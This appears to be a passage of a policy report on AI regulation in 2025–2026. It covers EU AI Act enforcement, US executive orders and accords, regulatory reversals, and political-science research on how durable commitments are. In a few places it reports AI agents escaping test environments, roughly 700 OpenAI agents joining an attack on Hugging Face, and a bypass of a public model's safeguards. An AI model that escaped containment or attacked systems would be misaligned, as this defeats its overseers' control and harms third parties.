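Other parts of the AI Act do bind users. The Act bans certain uses, such as scraping facial images from the internet to build recognition databases. Since 2 December 2026 it has also banned AI systems that generate non-consensual sexual images. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports that this ban covers both using and selling such systems, and that fines can reach €35 million or 7% of turnover.

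These rules restrain local people, but they don't address the danger that made Anthropic withhold Mythos. Of the 127 prohibitions in the twenty-jurisdiction study, 90 concern how people use AI. Most deal with manipulation, children's safety or human rights. One of the 127 prohibits help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and none covers offensive cyber capability.

Ordinary criminal law covers much of what AI safety laws leave out. The Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, a 2001 treaty with about 80 parties, requires them to criminalise breaking into computers, intercepting data and damaging systems. The convention is less helpful before an attack. Its offence of supplying or obtaining hacking tools covers programs designed or adapted primarily for crime, so it would not normally apply to a general-purpose model used to repair software.

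Cybersecurity law deals mainly with carelessness. Under the EU's NIS2 Directive, operators of essential services must manage their security risks, warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident, and give a fuller notification within 72 hours. A similar law, the Digital Operational Resilience Act, covers banks. These laws would help a supplier worried that a thief might steal a customer's access to its model, but they do much less about a customer that deliberately attacks someone else.

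The EU's dual-use regulation controls exports of goods and software with both civilian and military uses, including electronic transfers. It covers some hacking software, but its category for intrusion tools is limited to software specially designed for that purpose, which probably excludes general-purpose models. The supplying country's export law may be more useful, because a new government in the receiving country cannot repeal it. The US showed it was ready to use such powers even on hosted models with its order of 12 June 2026, which according to CSIS blocked access to Mythos and Fable for anyone who was not a US citizen.

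None of these laws can recall a copy of a model's weights. CEPS's *Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (2026), from a Brussels think tank, gives the example of DeepSeek, a Chinese model. Italy banned its app within 72 hours in early 2025, but people could still freely download the weights.

The gap is widest for intelligence services. The AI Act's exemption would cover a system that a security service uses exclusively for national security, though Anthropic would still have its duties for a model that it also sells to the public. South Korea similarly exempts AI used solely for defence or security, and leaves the exact scope to a presidential decree, so a government can change the scope without changing the statute. The Council of Europe's treaty on AI also has a national security exception.

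The rules that do bind these services are in surveillance law. In the UK, the Investigatory Powers Act 2016 lets an intelligence agency hack into equipment if a minister issues a warrant and a judicial commissioner approves it. For a supplier worried about state hacking, that is a serious check, but the Act regulates such hacking rather than banning it. The British government decides separately whether to tell a software maker about a flaw or keep it for spying, under a policy that the signals intelligence agency GCHQ published in 2018. A new government could change that policy without a vote in parliament.

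A supplier that mainly fears misuse by the receiving state would do better to ask which agency gets access, who oversees that agency, and whether the terms let the supplier see how the agency uses the model.

### The first months of European enforcement

The EU has the strongest enforcement powers, so it is the best place to check whether an enforcer uses them. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission, acting through the AI Office, has been able to investigate and fine providers of general-purpose models (Wilson Sonsini, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026).

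*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes three steps the office can take. It can first demand documents and information from a model's provider. If those are not enough, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, with access that may include source code. If it finds a breach or a serious systemic risk, it can require the provider to fix the problem, restrict the model or withdraw it from the market. A provider can also offer commitments, which the Commission can make legally binding.

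Christoph calculates that the maximum fine of 3% of turnover would exceed €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company. He says fines for refusing information or access are capped at 1%, but CMS says the 3% limit applies to refusing access, and the 2024 text of Article 101 supports CMS.

According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the AI Office made its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after its powers began. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, later said the Office had asked the largest companies how they used outside experts to test their models and how they monitored models after release. She called outside testing an obligation under the AI Act. CSIS says the Act's text does not mandate it, so she may have been referring to the Code of Practice.

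In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents had escaped from test environments, and Anthropic reported that some of its agents had escaped too. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) presented these incidents as the first test of the EU's rules.

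It also exposed a dispute about what the Act covers. Some lawyers argue that it applies only to models already on the market, not to those still in testing. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports a Commission official's answer that the rules do not apply during testing but do once a model escapes and affects the EU market. This reading would narrow the gap that kept Mythos outside the Act in April. But the companies may challenge it in court, so a supplier or a foreign government should not treat it as settled.

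On 6 November the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about how many incidents had occurred and which had happened in Europe. Virkkunen told journalists in Lisbon that the companies had filed the required incident reports but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture (ECO, *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026). It had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies themselves sometimes did not know what their agents were doing.

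Virkkunen's remarks in November suggest that the October requests for information were less formal than an investigation, although Punto Informatico calls them one. She said that such requests always come first and that investigations were also possible. On 16 November, the AI Office updated the Act's advisory forum on its enforcement work (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). By early December, the Commission had not announced any fine, order to change or withdraw a model, or finding that a provider of a general-purpose model had broken the rules.

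Four months is too short to call this a failure. Christoph compares it with the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The Commission opened proceedings against X within months of that law's first duties applying to the largest platforms, but its early cases led to no fines in the first year. The Commission has since used the law on AI as well, opening an investigation into X in January 2026 over sexualised images made with the chatbot Grok, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

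Staffing is a better reason to doubt enforcement. Christoph writes that the AI Office's unit responsible for the riskiest models is small, and that few people outside it are qualified to evaluate them. He cites a report by Pour Demain, a think tank, which recommended at least 160 staff by 2030 just to supervise general-purpose models. The office has hired outside help, including the American evaluator METR for work on loss of control. CEPS argues that the EU needs to be able to test offensive cyber capabilities in-house, because otherwise the office would have to rely on developers' reports without being able to check them. This is also an argument for giving the office access to advanced models, because its staff need that access to learn how to test them.

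### Whether governments write good AI laws

Tabarrok (2024), in *AI Regulation is Unsafe*, disputes the assumption made so far that enforcing a safety law makes AI safer. He doubts that governments have the right incentives to reduce extreme risks, because politicians answer to voters in their own country and may leave office before the consequences arrive.

A commenter replied that companies are no better, since they care about the next quarter's profit. Tabarrok answered that a farmer about to retire will still look after the soil, because exhausted soil would lower the price of the farm. A company's value likewise depends on its future earnings, so its owners have a reason to protect them, while a politician at the end of a term has nothing comparable to sell. Tabarrok conceded that companies' incentives are badly wrong in important ways, and said the question was whether governments could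 be relied on to improve them.

The farm example works because the farmer owns the soil. If the farmer were poisoning a river used by people downstream, the farm's sale price might not fall at all. Catastrophic AI risk is more like the river, since most of the victims would be strangers to the company, and its owners can lose no more than the company is worth. The commenter's other good reply was that the argument is too broad, because democracy does not fail at everything, as it would if elected politicians followed only their own interests until their terms ended.

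Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, raised a different objection. He said supporters of regulation already know it often goes wrong, but support it because they expect an unregulated race to be worse. He compared regulating to operating on a patient who will probably die without surgery. He did not want more AI regulation in general, and worried that large companies would shape the rules to suit themselves. At a minimum, he proposed requiring companies to tell the public what their internal systems can do and to justify their safety claims.

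Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, was not persuaded. He thought supporters had written too little about how regulation could backfire, for example by concentrating power in governments that might be worse than companies at making AI safe. Much of this disagreement is about how dangerous unregulated AI would be. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 80% will accept a clumsy law more readily than someone who puts it at 10%.

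*Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk* uses fictional stories to describe how bad laws could do harm. In one, a safety researcher has to spend months fixing a model's trouble recognising unusual faces because an outdated regulation requires it, while she worries about dangerous abilities that nobody has explored. In others, officials favour large companies with government connections, research moves to less cautious countries, and licensing rules give a few developers a monopoly. The stories are not evidence that any of this will happen, but the first is a useful warning that a country could strictly enforce such a law and be less safe because of it.

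Some defenders of regulation answer with a general case for safety oversight, and others defend particular laws. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, argues that removing safety oversight to win an AI race will not make a country secure. A 2025 commentary by LawAI, a legal research institute, defends RAISE and SB 1047, a stricter California bill that the governor had vetoed. It replies that both were fairly good on the points critics raised, such as protecting small start-ups. The second kind of answer is more useful to a supplier, who has to judge actual laws.

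Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, take a position between the two. They would avoid heavy regulation for now while building the government's ability to regulate well later. The UK is close to this, with a strong testing institute and no AI safety statute. A supplier that shared their view might trust a country with few rules and skilled officials more than one with many rules that nobody can apply.

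Tabarrok's argument is also relevant to elections, because short terms in office could produce weak laws as well as short-lived ones. If politicians pay little attention to anything beyond their own term, they may write laws that look good immediately and leave the costly parts, such as funding a regulator, to their successors.

### Signs of a strong law

An outsider can learn a lot from the text of a law. The four-part test for incident reporting also works for other duties. For example, a duty to test a model is weak if the law doesn't specify who sees the results, what counts as failing, or what happens next. In the twenty-jurisdiction study, fewer than a quarter of the provisions on risk assessment required anyone to share the assessment with a named authority.

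How much a fine matters depends on the size of the company. A $1 million fine is 0.5% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $200 million, but only 0.005% for one that takes in $20 billion. A regulator's power to order a model withdrawn may matter more than a fine to both companies.

What a law regulates also matters. Hyperdimensional's *The Political Economy of AI Regulation* objects to laws that regulate models rather than what people do with them. Whether or not that view is right as general policy, a supplier choosing who receives its models has reason to value rules on how people use them, because those are the rules that local customers can break.

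A supplier should also check whether officials can update the rules. Both the EU and South Korea treat the amount of computation used in training as a sign that a model may be dangerous, but this sign becomes less reliable as developers learn to train equally capable models with less computation. The EU can also designate a model trained with less computation as a systemic risk based on its capabilities. That makes its law less likely to go out of date, though it also gives officials more discretion.

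Other signs of enforcement are outside the law's text. Budgets and job advertisements show whether the regulator has qualified people, and published decisions show whether it will act against a company with powerful friends. This evidence takes time to build up, so a new law will usually lack it. An absence of fines may mean that companies comply or that nobody is checking, so a supplier can learn more from what the regulator did after a known incident. In the EU's case, the AI Office asked about the escaped agents, was not satisfied with its overall picture, and asked again. Asking is better than silence, but what the office does with the answers will be stronger evidence.

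## How AI rules have changed when governments changed

A well-written law with a capable regulator can still lose its force when a new government takes office. The best-known case in AI is from the United States, where President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, an instruction to federal agencies, on 30 October 2023 (*Executive Order 14110*, 2023). His administration used the order and a Cold War law on industrial production to require developers of the largest models to report their training runs and safety-test results to the government.

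Donald Trump revoked the *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* on 20 January 2025, the day he took office, and the AGORA database now lists it as defunct. Congress did not have to vote, because presidents can issue and revoke executive orders on their own. The Republican platform had promised the repeal six months earlier, so anyone relying on the order had warning but no way to stop the repeal.

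The government's testing of AI models continued after the order ended. Biden's Commerce Department set up the US AI Safety Institute to evaluate advanced models, and in June 2025 the department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The centre kept its testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, and in 2026 it added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. CSIS treats the new name, and the British institute's change from "Safety" to "Security", as signs that governments had stopped talking about AI safety, but the American centre's testing agreements increased after it was renamed.

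### Federal pressure on state laws

Trump had no federal AI safety statute to repeal, so his administration targeted state AI laws. Congress can override state law (preemption), and in 2025 Republicans tried to bar states from regulating AI for ten years. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove that moratorium from a budget bill (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). A second attempt that November, reported in Quinlan's *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (2025), also failed.

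Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) lists the steps Trump then took without Congress. An executive order of 11 December 2025 told the attorney general to form a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court. It also withheld some federal broadband money from states with "onerous" AI laws. In March 2026 the White House proposed a light national standard, and in July the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a statement that some state AI laws conflict with federal regulation. None of these steps is a statute, and the privacy group EPIC argues that neither a president nor an agency can cancel a state law.

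In May 2026 Colorado replaced its AI Act with a weaker law. The original, passed in 2024, was aimed mainly at discrimination in decisions such as hiring and lending, and legislators had delayed its start to the end of June 2026. Elon Musk's company xAI sued, and the Justice Department joined the case, according to the law firm Pillsbury. Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement, which is based on notifying the people affected, on 14 May, before any court had ruled. EPIC said it removed "many important safety and testing requirements". Polis had also signed the original, so no election explains the change. Businesses had complained about the law from the start, and the lawsuit added to the pressure.

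Colorado's act dealt with discrimination rather than catastrophe, so it is related to safety regulation but not quite an example of it. State laws on advanced models fared better than Colorado's. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in the same month as Trump's order against state laws, and Illinois later approved a stricter bill. Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law in 2026, although the tech trade group CCIA had asked him to veto it.

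### From deregulation to screening

In the spring of 2026, the administration that had revoked Biden's order began reviewing advanced models. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) describes the administration's earlier policy as firmly hands-off and attributes the shift to Claude Mythos. Kevin Hassett, the president's economic adviser, said officials were studying an order that would allow the release of models with serious security implications only after they had been "proven safe".

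An early draft of Trump's executive order asked developers to give the government access to their most capable models up to 90 days before release, according to Politico reporting cited by SiliconANGLE (2026). Trump postponed one signing ceremony because he feared the policy would make the US lose its technological lead, then signed an order less than two weeks later (PBS's *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026)).

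The result was Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Under the order, the government develops a classified test of a model's hacking ability, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are dangerous enough to count as "covered". A developer can then choose to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and the two can choose those partners together. The order rules out any mandatory licence or approval for new models.

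This is weaker on paper than Biden's order, which made reporting compulsory, but in June 2026 the government used more force than it ever had under that order. On 12 June, Amazon told White House officials that someone had found a way around the safeguards in Anthropic's public model Fable 5. The government then issued the export order that shut down both Fable and Mythos. Two weeks later, OpenAI confirmed that, under pressure from the administration, it would at first release its GPT-5.6 models only to organisations the government had vetted. The risk consultancy RANE reports that OpenAI thinks this kind of process should not become the long-term default.

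In August the White House decided not to publish the screening framework, so other countries would have had little information about how strictly the US was supervising its developers. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology (Fortune, 2026).

More incidents brought more commitments. After OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that models had reached beyond their test environments, Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out its four layers:

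- controls on what models can do and access during training and use
- an internal team to check those controls
- an outside auditor to assess them
- an independent board committee to oversee the work

The accord created no legal duty, though Trump called it morally binding. Its text allows that the measures might one day belong in law.

In October Trump formed a task force, the Super Intelligence Force (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*). It told developers to report incidents and began work under a 120-day timetable (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). On 3 December officials and the companies that signed the AI accord agreed that each company would have an internal team and an outside auditor by 31 December 2026, and would aim for a first board review by 31 January 2027 (CNA, *US administration officials met with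 signers of AI accord on Thursday*). These deadlines make the accord easier to check than most voluntary pledges, although a company that misses one will face only embarrassment and White House disapproval, not a fine.

### What the November midterms changed

On 3 November 2026 the Democrats won both houses of Congress, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). The new Congress does not sit until January 2027, so by early December the election had not changed any federal AI rules.

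The election had already changed a bill. In June, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan had circulated a draft federal law that would override some state AI laws for three years (Kelley (2026), in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). They introduced it in July as the FRONTIER Act. It covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, and it would have stopped states from adding duties on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. Sixteen days after the election, Trahan published an outline of a new version, which Obernolte has not signed on to. It would let stricter state laws stand and add audits where AI systems help to build their successors with little human involvement.

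Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, expects a law stricter than the FRONTIER Act in the first months of 2027, perhaps one that requires the most powerful models to be tested and approved. He thinks Trump might sign it, because AI companies are softening their opposition and the president will be looking for someone to blame for the election defeat. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), calls the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

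Democratic gains in the midterms may not be enough to change federal AI law. Trump keeps his veto, as Revell (2026) notes in *How Democrats’ midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI*, and Congress needs two-thirds of both houses to override it. If every member votes, that is 290 in the House and 67 in the Senate, so the Democrats would need about 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators. They would need only four Republican senators to get a bill past a filibuster.

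The midterms may tighten safety rules rather than loosen them, as the usual objection assumes elections do. A supplier that cut access before every election would sometimes cut off a country whose rules were about to get stricter.

### Delay in Europe

The EU's AI Act became law in the summer of 2024, just after an election that moved the European Parliament to the right. Its requirements were to take effect in stages. Those for high-risk uses, such as AI that screens job applicants or helps run a power grid, were due on 2 August 2026, or a year later for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

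In July 2025, executives of more than 40 European companies asked for a two-year pause to the EU's AI Act. The European Commission publicly refused, but in November it proposed a delay as part of a simplification package called the Digital Omnibus. The final law took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the rules for most high-risk uses were due to apply. It delayed those rules by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, and the rules for regulated products by 12 months, to 2 August 2028.

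Lobbying is the most likely main cause of the delay, but the Commission also had a practical reason, because the technical standards companies needed to comply were late. The Trump administration had also attacked European technology rules, though it is hard to tell from outside how much that mattered. The 2024 election probably made the Parliament more receptive to a delay, but Ursula von der Leyen led the Commission both when the EU adopted the duties and when it delayed them.

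The delay mostly affected organisations that use AI and firms that build it into products. The Commission began enforcing the rules for developers of general-purpose models on schedule on 2 August. For a supplier, this is less convenient than a delay to the developers' rules would have been, because its customers are hospitals, banks and power companies, and the postponed duties are among the few that would have bound them. The same Omnibus also tightened the rules by adding the ban on systems that generate non-consensual sexual images.

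### Laws that never arrived

Canada's government introduced its Artificial Intelligence and Data Act in June 2022 as part of a larger privacy bill. Parliament was still working on it in January 2025, when Prime Minister Justin Trudeau announced his resignation and ended the parliamentary session, which cancelled all unfinished bills. His party, the Liberals, stayed in power under Mark Carney after the April election. Carney appointed Canada's first AI minister, Evan Solomon, who said he would not bring the bill back as it stood and wanted less emphasis on regulation.

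Australia dropped its proposed AI guardrails without a change of government. The Labor government proposed ten mandatory guardrails for high-risk AI in September 2024, including testing, record-keeping and human oversight. Voters re-elected it in May 2025 with a larger majority. That August the Productivity Commission, the government's economic advisory body, recommended pausing the guardrails. In December the government dropped them in its National AI Plan, choosing to rely on existing laws and a new AI safety institute instead.

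In the UK, Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding rules for the few companies developing the most powerful models. That July, the King's Speech, which sets out the government's plans for legislation, repeated the idea in vaguer terms. Ministers then delayed the bill, reportedly in part to stay aligned with the new Trump administration. By November 2026 the country had a different prime minister, Andy Burnham (Bangladesh Chronicle, *US midterm results*), but still no law on advanced models.

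None of the three is strictly a regulatory reversal, because no legislature had adopted the rule. They still matter to a supplier tempted to reward a country for a law it has only promised, because a government serious about a bill in September can lose interest by the following December without losing office.

### Rules that survived

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on schedule in January 2026, after a change of government. The National Assembly had passed it on 26 December 2024, twelve days after impeaching President Yoon Suk Yeol for declaring martial law. Lee Jae-myung, from the rival Democratic Party, won the presidency in June 2025. His government granted a grace period on fines after companies complained that they were not ready.

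South Korea's change of government was a fairly easy test of its AI law, because Lee's party had voted for the law and already held a majority in the Assembly when it passed. A law that both main parties supported is likely to survive a change of government between them. This is useful to a supplier, who can look up how each party voted long before the next election. The suspended fines point to a different weakness, because South Korea kept the law but delayed the penalties for breaking it.

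Two British measures also survived a change of government. The Conservatives founded what is now the AI Security Institute in 2023, and Labour kept it after winning power in July 2024, renamed it and gave it more work. Labour also kept the Conservatives' Online Safety Act, whose main duties began in 2025. No statute protects the institute, so a minister could have closed it more easily than Parliament could have repealed a law. It probably lasted because both parties found it useful.

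California's SB 53 has not yet gone through a change of governor. Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025, and his successor takes office in January 2027.

### The record in one table

A government can disappoint a supplier by repealing its AI rules, enforcing them weakly, designing them poorly or misusing a model itself. In the table, "repeal" also covers weakening or delaying the rules.

| Rule or plan | Date | What changed | How it disappoints | Best explanation |
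|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 | January 2025 | Trump ended the reporting duties | Repeal | Election |
| Colorado AI Act | May 2026 | State replaced it with a weaker law before it began | Repeal | Lobbying, with federal pressure |
| EU AI Act, high-risk uses | July 2026 | EU delayed the duties by 12 to 16 months | Repeal | Lobbying and late standards |
| South Korea, fines under the AI Basic Act | January 2026 | Government suspended them for at least a year | Weak enforcement | Lobbying |
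| Canada, AI and Data Act | January 2025 | Bill lapsed | Never became law | Prime minister's resignation |
| Australia, mandatory guardrails | December 2025 | Government dropped the plan | Never became law | Lobbying and economic advice |
| UK, bill on advanced models | Promised July 2024 | Ministers kept postponing it | Never became law | Probably foreign pressure |
| US Executive Order 14409 | June 2026 | Government began voluntary screening | Poor design, since developers can decline | Incident (Mythos) |
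| White House accord | September 2026 | Six companies promised controls and audits | Poor design, since it has no penalties | Incidents (escaped models) |
| US testing institute | June 2025 | New name, more testing agreements | Survived | Use to both administrations |
| EU rules for general-purpose models | August 2026 | Enforcement began on time | Survived | Already in force when the delay passed |
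| South Korea, AI Basic Act | January 2026 | Law took effect on time | Survived | Support from both main parties |
| UK AI Security Institute | July 2024 | New government kept it | Survived | Use to both parties |
| UK Online Safety Act | July 2024 | New government kept and enforced it | Survived | Support from both main parties |

The last column involves judgement, because governments rarely admit to giving in to a lobby or a foreign power. The British entry is the least certain.

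This record supports the objection about elections only in part. The first seven rows describe rules or plans that a government cancelled, weakened, delayed or let lapse. Only the American order was clearly cancelled because voters had put a different party in power. South Korea suspended its fines under a new president whose party had backed the law. In the other five cases the same party or leadership stayed in office, so a supplier that watched only for elections would have missed most of the seven changes.

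The American order is also the only one of the seven that a government removed after its duties had begun to apply. The other governments acted before a duty or its fines had taken effect, or before there was a law. Rules may be most at risk between their announcement and their start date, when companies can foresee the cost and nobody has yet benefited. If so, a country with a law in operation deserves more credit than one with a stricter law due in two years. The evidence is limited because few AI rules have been in operation long enough for anyone to attack them.

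All seven retreats began or took place in 2025, under governments of the left and the right, which suggests a common cause. Leaders at the time worried about falling behind in AI, and the US government was hostile to regulation. CSIS notes that even the international AI summits dropped "safety" from their titles. If countries tend to weaken their rules together, a supplier cannot protect itself by spreading access to its models across many of them.

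Mythos and the escaped agents then pushed the US administration from removing safety rules to screening models, a shift that took about sixteen months with no election in between. Such events can change policy faster than voters can, but their influence can also fade. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all welcomed the June screening order (Fortune (2026)), but the scare they were responding to was only eight weeks old. Congress had still not passed a comprehensive AI law by December (Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*), so the order is as easy to revoke as Biden's was.

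The table contains no case of a government misusing a model it had received. That is weak reassurance, because an intelligence service that misused one would keep it secret. The closest public case involves the supplying country. The Stimson Center points out that the controls on Anthropic came after a public quarrel between the company and the government over military use of Claude, and that officials could use such controls to punish a company as well as to protect the public.

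These cases can't be used to estimate how often AI rules are reversed. The table is a hand-picked list of rules that people argued about, and rules that quietly survive rarely make news. CCIA counted 131 AI laws that American states enacted in 2025 alone, but that count doesn't include how many later lapsed or went unenforced, so it doesn't establish that replacements like Colorado's are rare. Measuring the rate would require a list of every rule in force on some date, compiled without knowing what happened next, and a check on each rule years later.

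## How long laws and international commitments outlast elections

Few AI rules are old enough to show how well they survive a change of government. Political scientists have a much longer record for other laws, treaties and military alliances, in one case going back to 1816. That record gives only limited support to the idea that elections make a country's promises unreliable, though it is more reassuring about foreign policy than about domestic business rules.

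### The commitment problem

A parliament that can pass a law can usually repeal it, and so can the next parliament, which means no government can fully bind its successor. Political scientists call this the commitment problem. A promise about future policy is credible only to the extent that breaking it would harm the government in power, which may not be the one that made it.

A government can have good reason to abandon its own plan even without an election or a change in its goals, as the economists Kydland and Prescott (1977) showed in *Rules Rather than Discretion*. Suppose a government wants nobody to build on a flood plain, so it announces that it will never pay for flood defences there. If people build anyway, the same government will want to protect their houses. People can foresee this, so they build despite the announcement.

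An election adds the risk that the next government will have different goals. Suppose dropping a rule would do any government 4 points of harm through lost votes, court cases and damaged relations abroad. A government that would gain only 2 points from dropping the rule will keep it. If an election brings in a party that would gain 6 points, the rule is in danger. If the harm were 8 points, the rule would be safe under both parties. A supplier can do little about what a foreign party wants, but it can find out what a government would lose by dropping a rule.

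Levy and Spiller (1994), in *The Institutional Foundations of Regulatory Commitment*, examined what keeps governments to their promises in the telephone industry. A telephone company cannot move its cables elsewhere, so a government can attract it by promising fair prices and then cut those prices once the network is built. They compared Argentina, Chile, Jamaica, the Philippines and the UK, and found that companies invested where three restraints worked together: limits on the regulator's discretion, limits on changing the regulatory system, and courts or similar bodies that could enforce both.

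The best way to provide these restraints varied by country. Statutes were difficult to change in Chile, so putting detailed rules in them gave companies some security. In the UK, a government with a parliamentary majority can change a statute quickly, so the stronger safeguard was the company's licence, which the regulator could not alter without the company's consent or a reference to the competition authority.

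### Who can block a repeal

A veto player is a person or body whose consent is needed to change a law, such as a president, a second chamber or a coalition partner. In *Veto Players*, Tsebelis (2002) argues that policy is harder to change when a country has more veto players, when their preferences are further apart, and when the members of each body agree among themselves.

The positions of those who can block a change in the law matter as much as their number. Suppose the current law is at 5 on a strictness scale from 0 to 10, the president prefers 3, and the senate prefers 7. The law is stuck, because the senate will block any loosening and the president will block any tightening. If an election brings in a president who prefers 1, the law stays at 5. If it instead brings in a senate that prefers 2, the president and senate both want a looser law and can agree on one.

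A second chamber that prefers 6 would make no difference while the senate is at 7, since the senate already blocks every loosening. But if the senate moves to 2, the second chamber would still protect the law. An extra veto player can therefore be useful insurance even when it looks redundant, especially if voters choose it at a different time from the others.

A country with few veto players can still have durable laws if its main parties agree. A British government with a majority in the House of Commons faces little formal resistance, because the House of Lords can delay most bills but not stop them. The Online Safety Act survived the 2024 change of government because both main parties supported it. This protection lasts only as long as the parties agree, whereas a veto player can stop a new government from repealing a law.

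The US Congress leaves some important laws alone for years and changes others soon after passing them. Maltzman and Shipan (2008), in *Change, Continuity, and the Evolution of the Law*, examine whether the politics at the time of enactment partly explains this, focusing on whether different parties controlled the presidency and Congress and how far the House and Senate disagreed. In principle, such divisions could make a law either more or less likely to be changed later. A law that needed votes from both parties has defenders in both when power changes hands, but it may also contain awkward compromises that both want to reopen.

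Maltzman and Shipan count changes that strengthen a law as well as those that weaken it, so an amendment does not necessarily weaken a country's commitment. A supplier that treated every amendment as a warning would penalise countries for strengthening their rules.

### Regulators outside a minister's control

A government can make a rule more durable by assigning enforcement to a regulator that ministers do not control. In *The Formal Independence of Regulators*, Gilardi (2005) scored the legal independence of such regulators across 17 European countries and seven sectors. He based the scores on features such as how a regulator's head gets and keeps the job, whether the regulator controls its own budget, and its obligations to the government and parliament.

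His results fit two motives for making a regulator independent. A government may want to reassure investors, as in the telephone industry. If it expects to lose office, it may also want to put its policy out of the next government's reach, even though this limits its own control too. Competitive elections can therefore lead politicians to build more durable institutions, whereas the objection about elections assumes the opposite.

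Legal independence has limits. A regulator's head may have a fixed term and still avoid upsetting the minister who decides on reappointment. A legislature can cut the regulator's budget or abolish it. Those steps are at least visible, whereas a minister who runs enforcement directly can quietly tell officials to work on something else.

### How often countries leave treaties

Treaties discourage countries from breaking promises by giving other countries a stake in them. In *Exiting Treaties*, Helfer (2005) examined multilateral treaties registered with the United Nations and counted 1,547 formal exits and 32,021 ratifications between 1945 and 2004, or about one exit for every 21 ratifications. Of 5,416 multilateral treaties concluded after 1945, only 191 (3.5%) had lost a member this way.

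These figures show that exit is uncommon, but Helfer does not consider it extremely rare. Since 1975, countries had left multilateral treaties about once every ten days. Older treaties were more likely to have lost members, and 14% of those concluded in the first five years after the Second World War had done so. They had been open to exit for longer, and Helfer suggests some had also become outdated.

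Some of these exits were harmless. A country may leave an old convention because it has joined a revised version, or because its foreign ministry is clearing out obsolete treaties. But the count also leaves out treaties without an exit clause and countries that secretly break a treaty while remaining members. Helfer's records rarely include a reason for leaving and don't show whether a few countries account for most exits, so they can't be used to determine how much elections matter.

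von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2026), in *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?*, get closer to the causes. They used news reports, archives and other sources to identify 387 withdrawals from international organisations between 1914 and 2022. This comes to three or four a year across all countries, with no increase in recent years. About 90% of threats to withdraw came to nothing, and roughly half of the countries that did leave later returned.

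Countries were more likely to withdraw from international organisations when their preferred policies had moved away from other members', or when they were losing power relative to those members. Populism and nationalism were not systematically linked to withdrawal, though they contributed in some cases. A supplier that placed less trust in every country with a populist government would therefore often be wrong, at least about whether those countries would remain members.

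Domestic politics can still matter a great deal in a particular country. The US left UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific body, under Ronald Reagan and returned in 2003 under George W. Bush. It left again in 2018 under Donald Trump and returned in 2023 under Joe Biden. In 2025, with Trump back in office, it announced that it would leave again at the end of 2026. The last three moves followed a change of party in the White House.

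The US government has also announced plans to leave 66 international bodies, a list that von Borzyskowski and Vabulas call unprecedented. Only a handful of these are among the roughly 90 formal intergovernmental organisations the country belongs to. But their data end in 2022, before the announcement, so the lack of an upward trend until then is weak evidence about the years since.

Unlike quietly breaking a treaty, leaving one usually gives other countries a warning. Most international organisations require a member to wait six months to a year after announcing its withdrawal. Helfer points out that negotiators face a trade-off, because making exit easy persuades more countries to join, and perhaps to promise more, but gives members less reason to rely on one another.

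According to the political scientist Averell Schmidt, withdrawing from a treaty also damages a country's relations with the other members, which then ratify fewer agreements with it. Reactions vary widely, and the damage comes more from the other members' own experience of the withdrawal than from a general reputation for unreliability. If he is right, a receiving country has more to lose by leaving a treaty if the supplying country is also a member.

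### Military alliances under new leaders

Alliances are a harder test of a promise than most treaties, because keeping one may mean going to war. *Premature Alliance Termination* (Leeds and Savun, 2006) covers 304 two-country alliances formed between 1816 and 1989. Members broke 105 and renegotiated the main obligations of another 75, so 59% ended early by at least one government's choice. Of the rest, 47 served their purpose, 33 ended because a member lost its independence, and 44 were still running or had given way to a new alliance on the same main terms.

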